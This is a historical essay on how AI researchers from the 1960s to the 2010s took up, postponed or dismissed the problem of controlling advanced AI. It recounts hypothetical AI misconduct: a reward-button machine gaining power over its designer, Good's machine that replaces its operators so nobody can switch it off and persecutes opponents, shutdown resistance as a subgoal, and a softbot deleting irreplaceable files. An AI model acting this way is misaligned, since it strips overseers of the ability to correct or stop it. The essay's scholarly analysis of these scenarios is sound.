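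McCarthy judged that existing work on self-improving systems was too primitive to be dangerous, and concluded that policy on human-level AI could wait. He argued that by the time people understood AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about what each policy would lead to. They could also ask an intelligent system directly, and he suggested that one of their first questions would be about the consequences of the policies they might adopt towards it.

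The second reason has the same weakness as Good's proviso about docility. It may be sensible advice about the kind of machine McCarthy hoped for, whose builders understand how it reaches its answers. But the reward-button machine could use its answer as another way to control the designer.

He also considered whether people might decline to use AI in science, much as climbers don't count reaching a summit by helicopter. He thought that if science was going to become a game, it should happen later rather than sooner, because humanity had too many urgent problems to turn down any help. He expected AI built on existing knowledge to matter less to society than home computer terminals.

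Of the five claims that make up the control concern, McCarthy plainly denied only one, that people should act now. He accepted that machines far more capable than people were possible and left the timing wide open. He thought they could be dangerous by one route and probably safe by the other, and he believed that people could do something about the danger. He therefore postponed the problem but also rejected a substantial part of it, and quoting only one half of his letter would misrepresent him.

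About a year later he returned to the subject in a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1973), written with government support in mind, particularly from DARPA. He again said that machines would eventually do any intellectual task people can do, only faster and more reliably. He also thought people could prevent AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to, since an uncontrollable machine would benefit no one, even in a conflict. In that respect he considered AI less dangerous than nuclear or biological technology. He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" would use it successfully.

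He added that there was "little that can or should be done about this now", because the technology for controlling AI should be based on a better understanding of intelligence.

The memorandum states the argument for postponement more clearly than the letter does, but it leaves out the self-improving system. That weakens the argument, because the claim that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine only rules out people building one on purpose, and the designer with the reward button doesn't set out to build one. McCarthy may have left the example out because he was writing for funders, or because the memorandum is only about a page long and he had other things to say.

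### Whether they meant it

Powell calls the participants' claim that 1972 was too early to speculate about harms "disingenuous", mainly because they were willing to forecast when it suited them. They filled in a questionnaire about the next fifty years, and McCarthy expected AI to help people choose good policies at a time when, as she points out, the field had few clear successes. By the participants' own standard, McCarthy's prediction was premature too.

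This is a fair criticism of how McCarthy weighed the two sides, but it is less convincing as a charge of insincerity. In the letter, he speculated for about two pages and concluded that it was too early to set policy, not that it was too early to speculate. Powell also grants that the participants may really have thought it too soon to act.

McCarthy seems to have believed what he wrote. He gave much the same reason in a letter to a colleague and in a memorandum for people concerned with ARPA's money. The memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, also calls theoretical progress "disappointingly slow" and says that nobody understands intelligence well enough to define a programme with a substantial chance of producing it by a given date. He compared the difficulty to using DNA to design an artificial animal that has chosen properties and breeds true. He would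 be unlikely to volunteer all this if he had postponed the control problem just to please funders.

The machines of the day also support his view, since it is hard to say what experiment on control anyone could have run with them. Michie reported that a Stanford system could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, working blind, and that programs at Edinburgh could stack rings on pegs. He explained that a trip to the tobacconist would be much harder for a computer than guiding a spacecraft to the Moon and back, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

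But even in 1972, the field's immaturity was a poor excuse for postponing work on the listed harms that could come before human-like machines. McCarthy's reason for waiting was that control technology needs a theory of intelligence. Restricting who can search a large police database requires no such theory, and Green's outline itself proposed that the state monitor access to such systems as a counter-measure against megalomaniacs. Powell argues that the group neglected these earlier harms because it tied everything to the arrival of human-like machines.

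The argument is also weak on its own terms. In an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell pointed out that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers saw a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

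McCarthy could have answered that people know what an asteroid is, whereas in 1972 nobody knew what the machine would be like. But that is a reason to expect slow progress, which is normally a reason to start early. He had also allowed that the machine might be only five years away, so he needed either a quick solution or a warning sign to watch for, and he offered neither. He relied on having enough time between understanding how to build the machine and building it. His preferred route might allow that time, but on the other route people build the machine without understanding it, so the interval may never come.

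### Money and reputation

Powell gives more weight to money in Michie's case than in McCarthy's. James Lighthill singled out Michie's work in the critical report he submitted in 1972, which directly threatened Michie's funding. McCarthy explained in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* that the head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had asked Lighthill for the report to help the council decide which requests for support to grant.

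Michie knew by February 1972 that trouble was coming. Over the same period, his plans for the Serbelloni meeting changed. "Implications" replaced "responsibility" in the title, and the programme, which had listed only threats, now also listed benefits, including tools for artists and composers and an "overwhelming" contribution to science. Powell infers that Michie was by then partly defending his discipline.

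The timing fits, and the motive is a natural one. It explains the list of benefits rather well. But it doesn't explain the postponement, because Michie had the most to lose and was also the one who kept trying to go on. He spent the years after Lighthill's report asking for money to study the social effects of his own research. In February 1973, in an article that began by declaring that the new subject was here to stay, he told the readers of *Nature* that people might lose control of the systems their cities ran on. The participants who let the matter drop mostly worked in America or in industry, beyond Lighthill's reach. (American funding was under pressure too, so money may still have influenced them, and Powell says that sorting out individual motives will take further research.)

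Embarrassment is a more plausible explanation for the following decade. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the 1984 panel on the field's inflated expectations. Drew McDermott asked the speakers to imagine that the big government projects had failed, every start-up had collapsed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Roger Schank of Yale recalled a colleague telling him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years, and now admitted that he hadn't. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State said that researchers used to talk about cloning the human mind, which had scared him because it showed people mistaking weak theories for strong ones.

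Only one speaker, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop of *Science*, asked the field to take public fears seriously. He had just come from a seminar with members of the public, and he urged researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He argued that physicists were expected to care about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, so AI researchers should take some kind of position on what their work might do to people. The four speakers who followed him talked about expectations, funding, companies and science, and did not take up his suggestion, and Schank said that the press was irrelevant.

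Waldrop was asking about surveillance, unemployment and people becoming cogs in a machine, not superintelligence, so the speakers who passed over his suggestion were not ignoring the control concern. The panel does show a profession trying hard to lower expectations, and people doing that have little reason to talk in public about machines that outstrip their makers. That may well explain some of the silence of the 1980s, but it can't explain the Serbelloni meeting twelve years before the panel, where participants discussed exactly such machines with a foundation's funding.

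### The charge of denial

Russell wrote that researchers had put great effort into "various forms of denial" instead of thinking hard about the risk. He suspected the motive was tribalism, the instinct to defend one's group when outsiders seem to be attacking it. His main example was a report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He found it odd that researchers would defend AI by saying it could never reach its goal.

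That report came out in 2016, and most of Russell's other examples also postdate Bostrom's book. He may be right about them, but a passing remark in his article is more useful for the earlier period. He says that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had not publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible before that report. (Selmer Bringsjord had done so in 2012, but he was primarily a philosopher.) McCarthy certainly did not deny that his field could succeed, and if Russell is roughly right, neither did most other researchers who set the concern aside before 2014.

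Denial is also hard to test for, because anyone who disagrees with Russell can look like someone in denial. The charge needs evidence that a person saw the problem and avoided thinking about it. The closest evidence in the records from the 1970s is that McCarthy described the reward-button machine to Michie in 1972 but left it out of his 1973 memorandum. This is weak evidence, since the memorandum was only one page long. The people at Serbelloni wrote down their fears and mailed them to a foundation, which suggests they weren't avoiding the problem.

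Russell's reply to Yann LeCun applies to McCarthy as well. LeCun later argued that machines won't have destructive drives unless people build them in, which is close to what McCarthy told Michie about freedom and power. Russell answers that such drives arise as subgoals of almost any objective. A machine can resist being switched off without fearing death, because it can't pursue its objective once it is off.

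### The wrong kind of machine

The best defence of postponement is that safety work done in 1972 would have been about machines that hardly anyone went on to build. Most of the field was then working on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down what a machine knows as explicit statements and rules. Powell notes that researchers later largely abandoned this approach for neural networks, which learn from examples, and that the harms the Serbelloni group had predicted came about through methods it had not considered. Nobody in the group could have given this defence in full at the time, because it depends on what happened afterwards.

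Michie gives an example that shows how much would have been lost. A blind robot hand can pick something up, let go, or move between two places, "here" and "there". Its programmer supplies facts as separate logical statements, for instance that nothing can be in both places at once. The robot plans by deducing which series of actions will get a red object to "there". A person who distrusts the plan can read the statements and check the deduction line by line, and one could imagine a program doing the checking. A neural network stores what it has learned in a great many numerical connection strengths, which cannot be read this way. But the logical method was already struggling in 1973, when Michie reported that it took so many statements to say what each action leaves unchanged that automatic deduction was impractical for this toy problem.

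A research programme on "program-understanding programs" would probably have produced tools that were obsolete within a few decades. McCarthy's rule that control technology should wait for a better understanding of intelligence therefore looks prudent.

But some of the problem did not depend on how the machine worked. Wiener's warning about badly stated purposes applies to any machine that pursues one, whether it reasons in logic or learns from examples. The same is true of questions about who may switch a system off and what they need to know in order to do it. People could have worked on these in 1972 with little more than pencil and paper, and some of the results might have lasted. (How much they would have achieved is anyone's guess.)

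McCarthy's letter also suggests that the later machines did not take everyone by surprise. He described two routes to AI, one in which people understand what they build and another in which a system improves itself and people don't understand the result. He called the second potentially dangerous and described how it might go wrong, but put it aside because he expected the first to succeed. Researchers later built systems much more like the second.

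## The view that the concern arose within AI research

People who think hard about how to build a program that learns tend to think of examples like McCarthy's reward-button machine. If other researchers noticed the danger in the same way, the control concern is part of AI's own history, and it is odd to say that the profession dismissed it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the best-known argument of this kind in May 2015, in a reply to Ramez Naam, a writer who had earlier worked on search at Microsoft.

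### Naam and Alexander

In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Naam noted that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had recently warned that AI might lead to human extinction, were not AI researchers. He quoted four AI researchers. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that the popular fear wrongly equates intelligence with autonomy. Michael Littman of Brown University worried about trading programs crashing the economy, but called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. Andrew Ng said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to consciousness. Yann LeCun said that most people asking whether a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers.

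Naam also argued that companies have strong commercial reasons not to build a self-driving car that has opinions, asks for a raise or refuses to enter certain neighbourhoods, because nobody wants one.

That is a decent argument against the idea of machines developing desires of their own, which Samuel also disputed in 1960. It doesn't address Wiener's example of the bottle factory, where the machine has no desires and ruins its owner by following his instructions.

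In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander complained that Naam had quoted only the same few sceptics as every other article. He wrote that AI researchers, including leaders of the field, had helped to raise the issue "from the very beginning", and he offered a list as evidence. Each person on it had to work in AI or machine learning and be either a full professor at a good school, with many highly cited papers, or a well-respected scientist in industry. They also had to have publicly and strongly supported, more than once, some view of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

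The list named twelve people: Turing, Good, Stuart Russell, David McAllester, Hans Moravec, Shane Legg, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Richard Sutton and Andrew Davison. A note at the end named Edward Fredkin and Minsky as others to look into. Within days the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with such risks, published an approving summary, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015).

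Alexander thought the two camps held similar views and that their real disagreement was over when to start preparing. When someone asked LeCun to clarify, he had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, people still needed to think about it and design precautions.

Alexander's criteria are too broad because their "and/or" admits a researcher who expects a singularity and looks forward to it. His evidence for Moravec is a bookseller's description, which says that Moravec embraces a future in which machines rule the world. Davison, who works on robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote that he would try to state facts about the singularity without offering much opinion, though he was not in the "super-optimistic camp".

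Alexander and Naam were also mostly arguing about opinion in 2015. The statement Alexander quotes from Russell's website mentions the Future of Life Institute, which started in 2014, so Russell cannot have written it earlier. The statements Naam collected come from the same wave of publicity. The only sceptic's remark in either post dated before 2014 is LeCun's 2013 complaint that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, which is about hype rather than control. To find out whether the concern arose within the field, one has to look for the earliest statement on it by each person they name.

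### What became of Good's and Wiener's warnings

Good has the best claim of anyone on the list, and Alexander undersells him. He quotes the famous paragraph of 1965 but stops at "the last invention that man need ever make", just before the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Those are the only words in the passage about control. The omission is a common one: according to Gizmodo, writers who reprint the paragraph almost always leave out two of Good's important ideas. (Alexander also credits Turing's prediction that machines would take control to the wrong paper.)

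Good returned to the subject for more than twenty years. In an essay on the social implications of AI, Good (1962) was modest about the state of the art, suggesting that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline that Muehlhauser posted under his username, quotes Good as saying that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon justified thinking about it, because the repercussions would be so enormous. By 1970 he wanted someone to start an association for this purpose, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

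In the same paper he went beyond Wiener on the off switch. Wiener's operator has a working switch but doesn't know when to press it. Good imagined a machine that gets to influence who the operator is:

1. It recommends the appointment of its own operators, and recommends paying them well.
2. It picks older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces them with robots, so that nobody can switch it off.
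4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later has them imprisoned or executed if necessary.

He concluded that people should watch a machine's motivation, as they should a politician's. In 1982 he pointed out that philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, and suggested that one option was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it. This suggestion repeats the docility condition and has the same flaw.

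It is hard to find anyone in AI who took up the invitation. The nearest thing to Good's association was Michie's working party, which had Good's 1965 article among its papers and then lapsed. Apart from Good's own papers, the timeline's only entries between 1966 and 1982 are two novels, a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade about an arms race in thinking machines, and a 1974 essay by Julius Lukasiewicz that repeats Good's opening claim about human survival. Muehlhauser called the timeline incomplete, and it omits both McCarthy's letter and Michie's article in *Nature*. But most of the people who picked up Good's idea in those years seem to have been novelists and essayists.

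In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) said that people look at Good's argument, say "That sounds right", and go back to work as if its content were irrelevant. By this account, they neither reject the argument nor give a reason for postponing the issue. Russell was a small child in 1965, so his impression is better evidence for the 1980s and after.

Samuel answered Wiener later the same year. AI researchers then seem to have gradually dropped the discussion, and two researchers who began working on a very similar problem in 1994 did not mention Wiener.

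### Minsky and Fredkin

Minsky helped found the field and headed its most famous laboratory, so his support would greatly strengthen Alexander's case. But some of his statements are much better evidence than others.

The earliest passage, reprinted on the blog Afflictor, is from Minsky's (1961) survey article *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Minsky wrote that people were on the threshold of an era "quite possibly dominated" by intelligent problem-solving machines. Machines can dominate an era without ruling it, as cars did in the twentieth century, so the word need not be as ominous as it sounds on its own. In the next sentence, Minsky declined to guess what the future might bring.

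Five years later, Minsky wrote about self-improvement in an article that Scientific American partly reprints as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He argued that to improve itself substantially, a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one. If it had a model of its own workings, it could then apply its problem-solving ability to itself. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do this, though existing programs could only improve programs much simpler than themselves. This account of Good's first step is more careful than Good's own. The magazine added the word "warning" later, and any warning in the text is implicit, since Minsky was explaining how self-improvement might work.

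The plain warning comes from a journalist, Darrach (1970), who quoted Minsky in *Life* as saying that "man's limited mind" might not be able to control "such immense mentalities". Darrach also asked other people in the field about Minsky's timetable of three to eight years. Many thought it somewhat wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years", but by his account all of them agreed that there would be such a machine, and a number of computer scientists feared it. If he reported them accurately, this is remarkable evidence of opinion in 1970. However, Minsky denied having made the forecast. His denial may not have extended to the sentence about control, but it makes the article weak evidence that he said it.

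Minsky's best first-hand statement of the control concern is his 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who later popularised the word "singularity". Minsky warned that it is dangerous to hand over one's wishes without understanding exactly how they will be carried out, which is close to Wiener's point. The 2012 timeline lists the afterword among works on machines that follow their instructions to bad ends. A founder of AI had therefore put the concern in print, though in a work of fiction, where few of his colleagues would have looked for it.

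The example people now most often attribute to Minsky is about a machine given a mathematical task. In 2017 Russell said, without giving a source, that Minsky had pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent machine asked for as many digits of pi as possible would convert the planet, or even the reachable universe, into a machine for calculating pi. Russell's textbook has a version in which the task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Neither version has a date, and Minsky may well have said both, or said one that changed in the retelling.

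(Minsky was also in some sympathy with transhumanist hopes. Afflictor's *Marvin Minsky* describes an article of 1994 in which he foresaw intelligence running on nanotechnology instead of biology. One can welcome that future and still worry about careless wishes, so the sympathy doesn't cancel the afterword.)

Fredkin's statement is weaker still. In *This Could Be Important*, Pamela McCorduck (2019) recalled that more than forty years earlier Fredkin, then at MIT, had said he expected mature AIs to find people dull, and that they might keep people as pets. McCorduck knew the founders of AI well and wrote an early history of the field, so she is a good witness, but this is her memory of one remark. Being kept as pets would involve losing control, but in the remark she recalled, Fredkin did not say how that would happen or whether anyone could prevent it.

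### "The First Law of Robotics"

Etzioni, the first sceptic Naam quoted, co-wrote a 1994 paper on preventing machines from harming people, subtitled "a call to arms". Alexander seems not to have noticed the paper, which would have been his best reply.

Weld and Etzioni (1994) published *The First Law of Robotics* at AAAI-94, the field's main American conference. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. The paper begins with two examples of machines that do damage while obeying orders. A robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves the steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

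Their remedy was to give the machine standing constraints in addition to the user's goal. They defined two kinds of constraint within classical planning, in which a program searches for a series of actions that lead from the current state of the world to one where the goal is met.

- **dont-disturb(C)**: if some instance of the condition C is true at the start, it must still be true after every single action in the plan.
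- **restore(C)**: if some instance of C is true at the start, it must be true again when the plan ends, unless the user's goal itself requires it to be false.

The rule against causing harm outranks a direct order, so a softbot (a software agent) should refuse to free up disk space if the only way to do so is to destroy valuable files. The rule about tidying up does not outrank an order, so the softbot should obey a command even if that means leaving a file uncompressed that it found compressed.

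Dont-disturb requires only that the machine avoid adding violations. If someone tells it to keep a colleague's files private and one of them is already public, the machine does not have to fix that. Because only new violations count, a machine can satisfy any set of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing, so no set can contradict itself.

Suppose the constraint is that every file must either be on tape or still exist on the disk, and the planner is considering deleting a file called paper.tex. Before adding any action to the plan, the planner checks each of its effects against each constraint. Deleting paper.tex conflicts with the constraint unless the file is on tape, and the planner has four possible responses to a conflict. It can *disavow* the harm if the effect was already true at the start, which doesn't apply here because the file exists. It can *confront* the threat if the action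 only does harm under some condition that the planner can prevent, which doesn't apply either because deletion is unconditional. It can *evade* the threat by copying the file to tape first, or *refuse* to use the action and look for another way to free up space. The check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

None of this concerns superintelligence. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the machine knows everything relevant about its world, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has exactly the effects the machine predicts. They wrote that the "positronic brain" of Asimov's stories was not yet within reach. They worried that society would reject autonomous software unless there was a credible way to make it safe. They also considered having machines stop people from harming themselves, but guessed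 that users would find this extremely annoying.

Weld and Etzioni asked how to stop machines from causing harm while obeying orders, which is Wiener's question on a small scale. Their answer works only if somebody has thought of the right constraint beforehand. Wiener's factory owner would have needed to tell the machine not to bankrupt him. A more capable planner might also satisfy its constraints in ways nobody wanted. For example, it could meet a rule that a file must be on tape even if nobody could find the tape. Weld and Etzioni presented the scheme as an illustration, and ended by asking whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm.

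Their references include Asimov's 1942 story but nothing by Wiener or Good, and some of the planning methods they built on were McAllester's. Asimov's laws were under discussion at the time. Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) had just examined them across two issues of *IEEE Computer*. So two mainstream researchers came to part of the control concern by building software agents and reading science fiction, apparently without drawing on the warnings of the 1960s.

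Pynadath and Tambe (2001) replied to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms seven years later, with *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, a paper at a workshop on intelligent agents. A reply at a specialist workshop suggests that the problem received modest attention as a technical topic, but not that anybody was alarmed.

Etzioni later publicly disputed the danger from superintelligence, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* rebuts one of his articles. He may have been consistent, believing throughout that ordinary software needs ordinary safeguards and that talk of machines with their own will is a distraction. But the softbot of 1994 deleted the files without having a will of its own.

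### Russell's change of mind

Russell is the most prominent researcher on Alexander's list. In the 2017 interview, he said that he "can't claim to have thought too much" about containment and control early on. He wrote his first chess program at school in 1975. He knew the idea of machines getting out of hand from watching *2001* and a lot of *Star Trek*, but he was still a straightforward optimist about technology.

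By 1994, when he was finishing his textbook, he thought it obvious that building systems smarter than oneself raises a question of control, but he did not have a good understanding of exactly why control would fail. People offered analogies, such as gorillas, whose fate humans now decide. But gorillas did not consciously design humans, so the analogy leaves open whether a designer could do better.

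Russell has since argued that the field's standard way of building AI, which gives a machine an objective to pursue, becomes untenable because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that are uncertain what the objective is and therefore defer to people. Wiener made essentially the same diagnosis in a 1960 paper that Russell calls "quite inspiring". Although Russell entered the field in 1982, trained at Stanford and wrote its leading textbook, the argument had evidently not made much impression on him by 1994.

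Russell's account offers evidence both for and against the third reading. He maintains that the risk has always been "a thread in the field", though his first example is a Czech play from 1920. He also wonders why his colleagues do not ask themselves the question, and whether the reason is inertia or he has made a mistake. If the concern was always present in the field, few people pursued it.

### The later names

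From the 1990s on, it is hard to say who thought of what. Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists, opened in 1991, and according to Muehlhauser it hosted hundreds of discussions that Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in print. An AI researcher who raised the concern in 2007, unlike one who raised it in 1970, could easily have got it from the list.

Omohundro is the clearest case. He had been a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois and had done respected work on machine learning and machine vision. He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system will develop certain drives, whatever its goal. McCarthy's machine seeks power over its designer to get its button pressed, and Omohundro generalized that kind of example. He presented his ideas at the 2007 Singularity Summit, one of a series run by the Singularity Institute (the earlier name of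 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and then in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", which takes up Yudkowsky's call for "friendly AI". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) cited him for the point that the danger comes from indifference, because people need scarce resources for which an AI may have other uses. He may have worked out the argument alone, but without better evidence he can't count as an independent proponent, meaning a researcher who did not take the concern from transhumanist circles.

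Moravec is harder to classify. He wrote in 1988, before the mailing list existed, that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but argued for building them anyway because a bigger, more competent culture would be more likely to survive asteroids and plagues. The website for his later book hosts Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, so he was at least receptive to the idea. Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by comparing superintelligence to absolute power and urging careful preparation. Davison says he began to take the singularity seriously in 2006, partly because of Kurzweil's book.

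Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who is not on Alexander's list, presented "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" at a 2012 conference on general AI, according to his notes in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*.

The table gives each person's earliest dated statement. "Doubtful" means the person had a known tie to transhumanist or singularity circles, and "unclear" means the person wrote after those circles became active and could have drawn on them.

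| Person | Earliest dated statement | Standing in AI | Independence | Response from colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959, paper on perceptrons | Statistician and early theorist | Yes | Serbelloni group had his 1965 article in 1972; little else |
| Minsky | 1970, *Life* (second-hand); 1984, afterword to *True Names* | Founder of the field | Yes in 1970; doubtful by 1984 | Colleagues queried his dates in 1970 |
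| McCarthy | 1972, letter to Michie | Founder of the field | Yes | Discussed at Serbelloni, then dropped |
| Michie | 1972, questionnaire on "take-over" | Head of department, Edinburgh | Yes | Colleagues lost interest |
| Fredkin | Before about 1980, remark recalled in 2019 | Computer scientist, MIT | Probably | None recorded |
| Moravec | 1988, *Mind Children* | Roboticist, Carnegie Mellon | Doubtful | None recorded |
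| Weld and Etzioni | 1994, AAAI-94 (ordinary software agents) | University of Washington | Yes | Reply by Pynadath and Tambe in 2001 |
| Russell | 1994, textbook | Professor, Berkeley | Probably | Book widely used; few took up the question |
| Davison | 2006 by his own account; undated web page | Robot vision, Imperial College | Doubtful | None recorded |
| Omohundro | 2007, Singularity Summit | Former professor, Illinois | Doubtful | Singularity Institute cited him |
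| Legg | 2008, doctoral thesis | Later co-founder of DeepMind | Unclear | None recorded |
| McAllester | 2008–09, AAAI panel | Professor, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Unclear | Chaired its group on long-term control |
| Hutter | 2012, reply to Chalmers (singularity, hardly control) | Professor, Australian National University | Unclear | Chalmers answered him |
| Hibbard | By 2012, conference on general AI | University of Wisconsin | Unclear | None recorded |
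| Schmidhuber | 2012 on an intelligence explosion; **2014 or later** on control | Professor, Lugano | Unclear | None recorded |
| Shanahan | 2012 on the singularity; **2014 or later** on control | Professor, Imperial College | Unclear | None recorded |
| Sutton | **2014 or later**, Future of Life Institute talk | Professor, Alberta | Unclear | None recorded |

Sutton, Shanahan, Schmidhuber, Hutter and Davison, five of the twelve researchers Alexander listed, lose most of their value as evidence under this test because they either spoke too late or said little about control. His claim about "the very beginning" still holds, because Turing and Good were there. McCarthy and Michie, whom he did not list, would support it better than most of the people he did. He wanted living researchers with high citation counts, which was sensible for an argument about 2015 but led him to the wrong decades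 for one about the concern's origins.

Muehlhauser instead concluded from his timeline that the ideas grew gradually as they "passed from mind to mind". That may be true of the people who ended up on mailing lists, though such links are hard to find within AI. Michie knew Good and his article, but Weld and Etzioni started from Asimov, and Russell knew the idea from films. AI researchers seem to have arrived at the same worry several times, more or less starting over each time.

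Two of the researchers Alexander cites in support also described colleagues who are not in the table, and their accounts differ. McAllester wrote on his blog that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". People who reject the premise that such machines are coming never reach the question of control. Russell reported that senior people who had never publicly shown any concern privately thought the field needed to take the issue very seriously. He was writing after the subject had become respectable, when it was much easier to say so.

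## What AI textbooks told students

Russell's and McAllester's accounts of what their colleagues believed are hard to check. Textbooks are better evidence in one respect, because nobody can revise a 1995 edition to fit what they came to think in 2015.

Most AI textbooks from before 2014 do not discuss the control concern, but the most widely used one, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, discussed the consequences of AI succeeding in every edition. Russell wrote it with Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who later directed research at Google, and they changed their treatment of the subject a good deal between 1995 and 2010.

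### "What If We Do Succeed?"

A scene in David Lodge's comic novel *Small World* inspired the title of the last section of the 1995 edition. Russell recalls the scene in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on the control problem. A young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent rivals what follows if everyone agrees with them, and the question disconcerts them because they have been more interested in arguing with one another than in truth. Russell realized that one could ask the leading figures in AI a similar question.

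Russell and Norvig answered the question mildly in 1995, writing that the trends "seem not to be too terribly negative". Russell's later descriptions make the section sound more neutral. In *Human Compatible* he wrote that it pointed to good and bad outcomes and reached "no firm conclusions", and in his 2017 interview he called the picture in 1994 "fairly balanced", with mass unemployment as one obvious drawback and control as another. These descriptions aren't unfair, but the original wording leans towards reassurance.

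Russell's slides for a later talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, reproduce a longer passage. The first paragraph is about Lodge's novel. The second is about human extinction and ends, "Something to think about, anyway." According to the second, nobody had argued, "to our knowledge", that a burnt-out Earth would be preferable to a civilised one, but futurists such as Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec had suggested that humanity's survival might seem less important once it had created higher intelligence.

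The slides cite no source for these paragraphs. They probably come from the 1995 textbook, since they use the same anecdote and the speaker says "our" despite being alone on stage. If so, that edition introduced students to extinction as something a few futurists might accept. The control concern, by contrast, is about people who want to survive but cannot stop the machine.

### The second edition

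Russell and Norvig added a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI to the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in 2003. They listed six things that might go wrong, including that people might lose their jobs or have too much or too little leisure. The last item was that the success of AI "might mean the end of the human race".

Readers often associate this phrase with the 2010 edition, but it appeared seven years earlier. It is easy to misuse because, like the items about jobs and leisure, it names a possibility that the authors discussed but did not predict.

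Their discussion in 2003 was mostly reassuring. They suggested that robots conquer the world in so many stories because they represent the unknown, as witches and ghosts did in older tales. They thought robots were probably no more credible a threat than witches and ghosts, provided that people properly designed them to adopt their owners' goals. They argued that humans are aggressive partly because of natural selection, and that nobody has to build aggression into a machine.

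This is the closest any of the major textbooks came to dismissing the concern. The comparison with witches is rather scornful, and the point about aggression resembles what McCarthy had told Michie about robots and power. But the conclusion depends on the machine being "properly designed". The machine in Wiener's bottle factory does adopt its owner's goal, exactly as he stated it, and bankrupts him. Russell and Norvig made safety depend on proper design but didn't explain how to achieve it.

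They also made an exception for Good's intelligence explosion, which they thought deserved further consideration. They quoted Good and Vinge but objected that every earlier technology had followed an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially for a while and then levelling off. They then discussed Moravec, who was not much alarmed by robots displacing people because he regarded the robots as humanity's children.

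### The third edition

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook came out in late 2009 with a 2010 copyright date. They kept the list of six risks but replaced the one about privacy with one about undesirable uses of AI. They wrote a paragraph or two on most of the risks and about three and a half pages on the risk that AI might end the human race.

The passage about witches and ghosts survived, but the reassurance that had followed it did not. Instead, Russell and Norvig considered whether an AI system is riskier than ordinary software, and discussed three ways in which it might be:

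1. It may misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system could mistake something harmless for an attack and retaliate, killing billions. They did not think this peculiar to AI, since a person could make the same mistake, and they recommended checks and balances to stop one error from spreading.
2. It may have the wrong goal. If people tell a machine to minimise human suffering, its best plan may be to kill everyone, because people will always find some way to suffer. A human assistant would realise that the instruction was not meant literally.
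3. It may learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. They considered this the most serious risk and the only one unique to AI, and they discussed Good's explosion under this heading.

The example about suffering has the same structure as Wiener's factory, with far worse results. In 2003 Russell and Norvig had proposed that machines adopt human goals as the solution, but they now saw stating those goals as part of the problem.

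They then turned to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposals of 2008 for "Friendly AI". As they summarised him, designers should build in a desire not to harm people from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will learn and change. Russell and Norvig concluded that the challenge was one of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with setting rules so that agents who pursue their own ends produce the result the designer wants. They had taught the subject in an earlier chapter. On their account, people would need a system of checks and balances under which AI systems could evolve, and goals that stayed friendly as they did so. (The economic framing seems to be theirs. Yudkowsky was more concerned with getting one machine's goals right than with balancing several machines against one another.)

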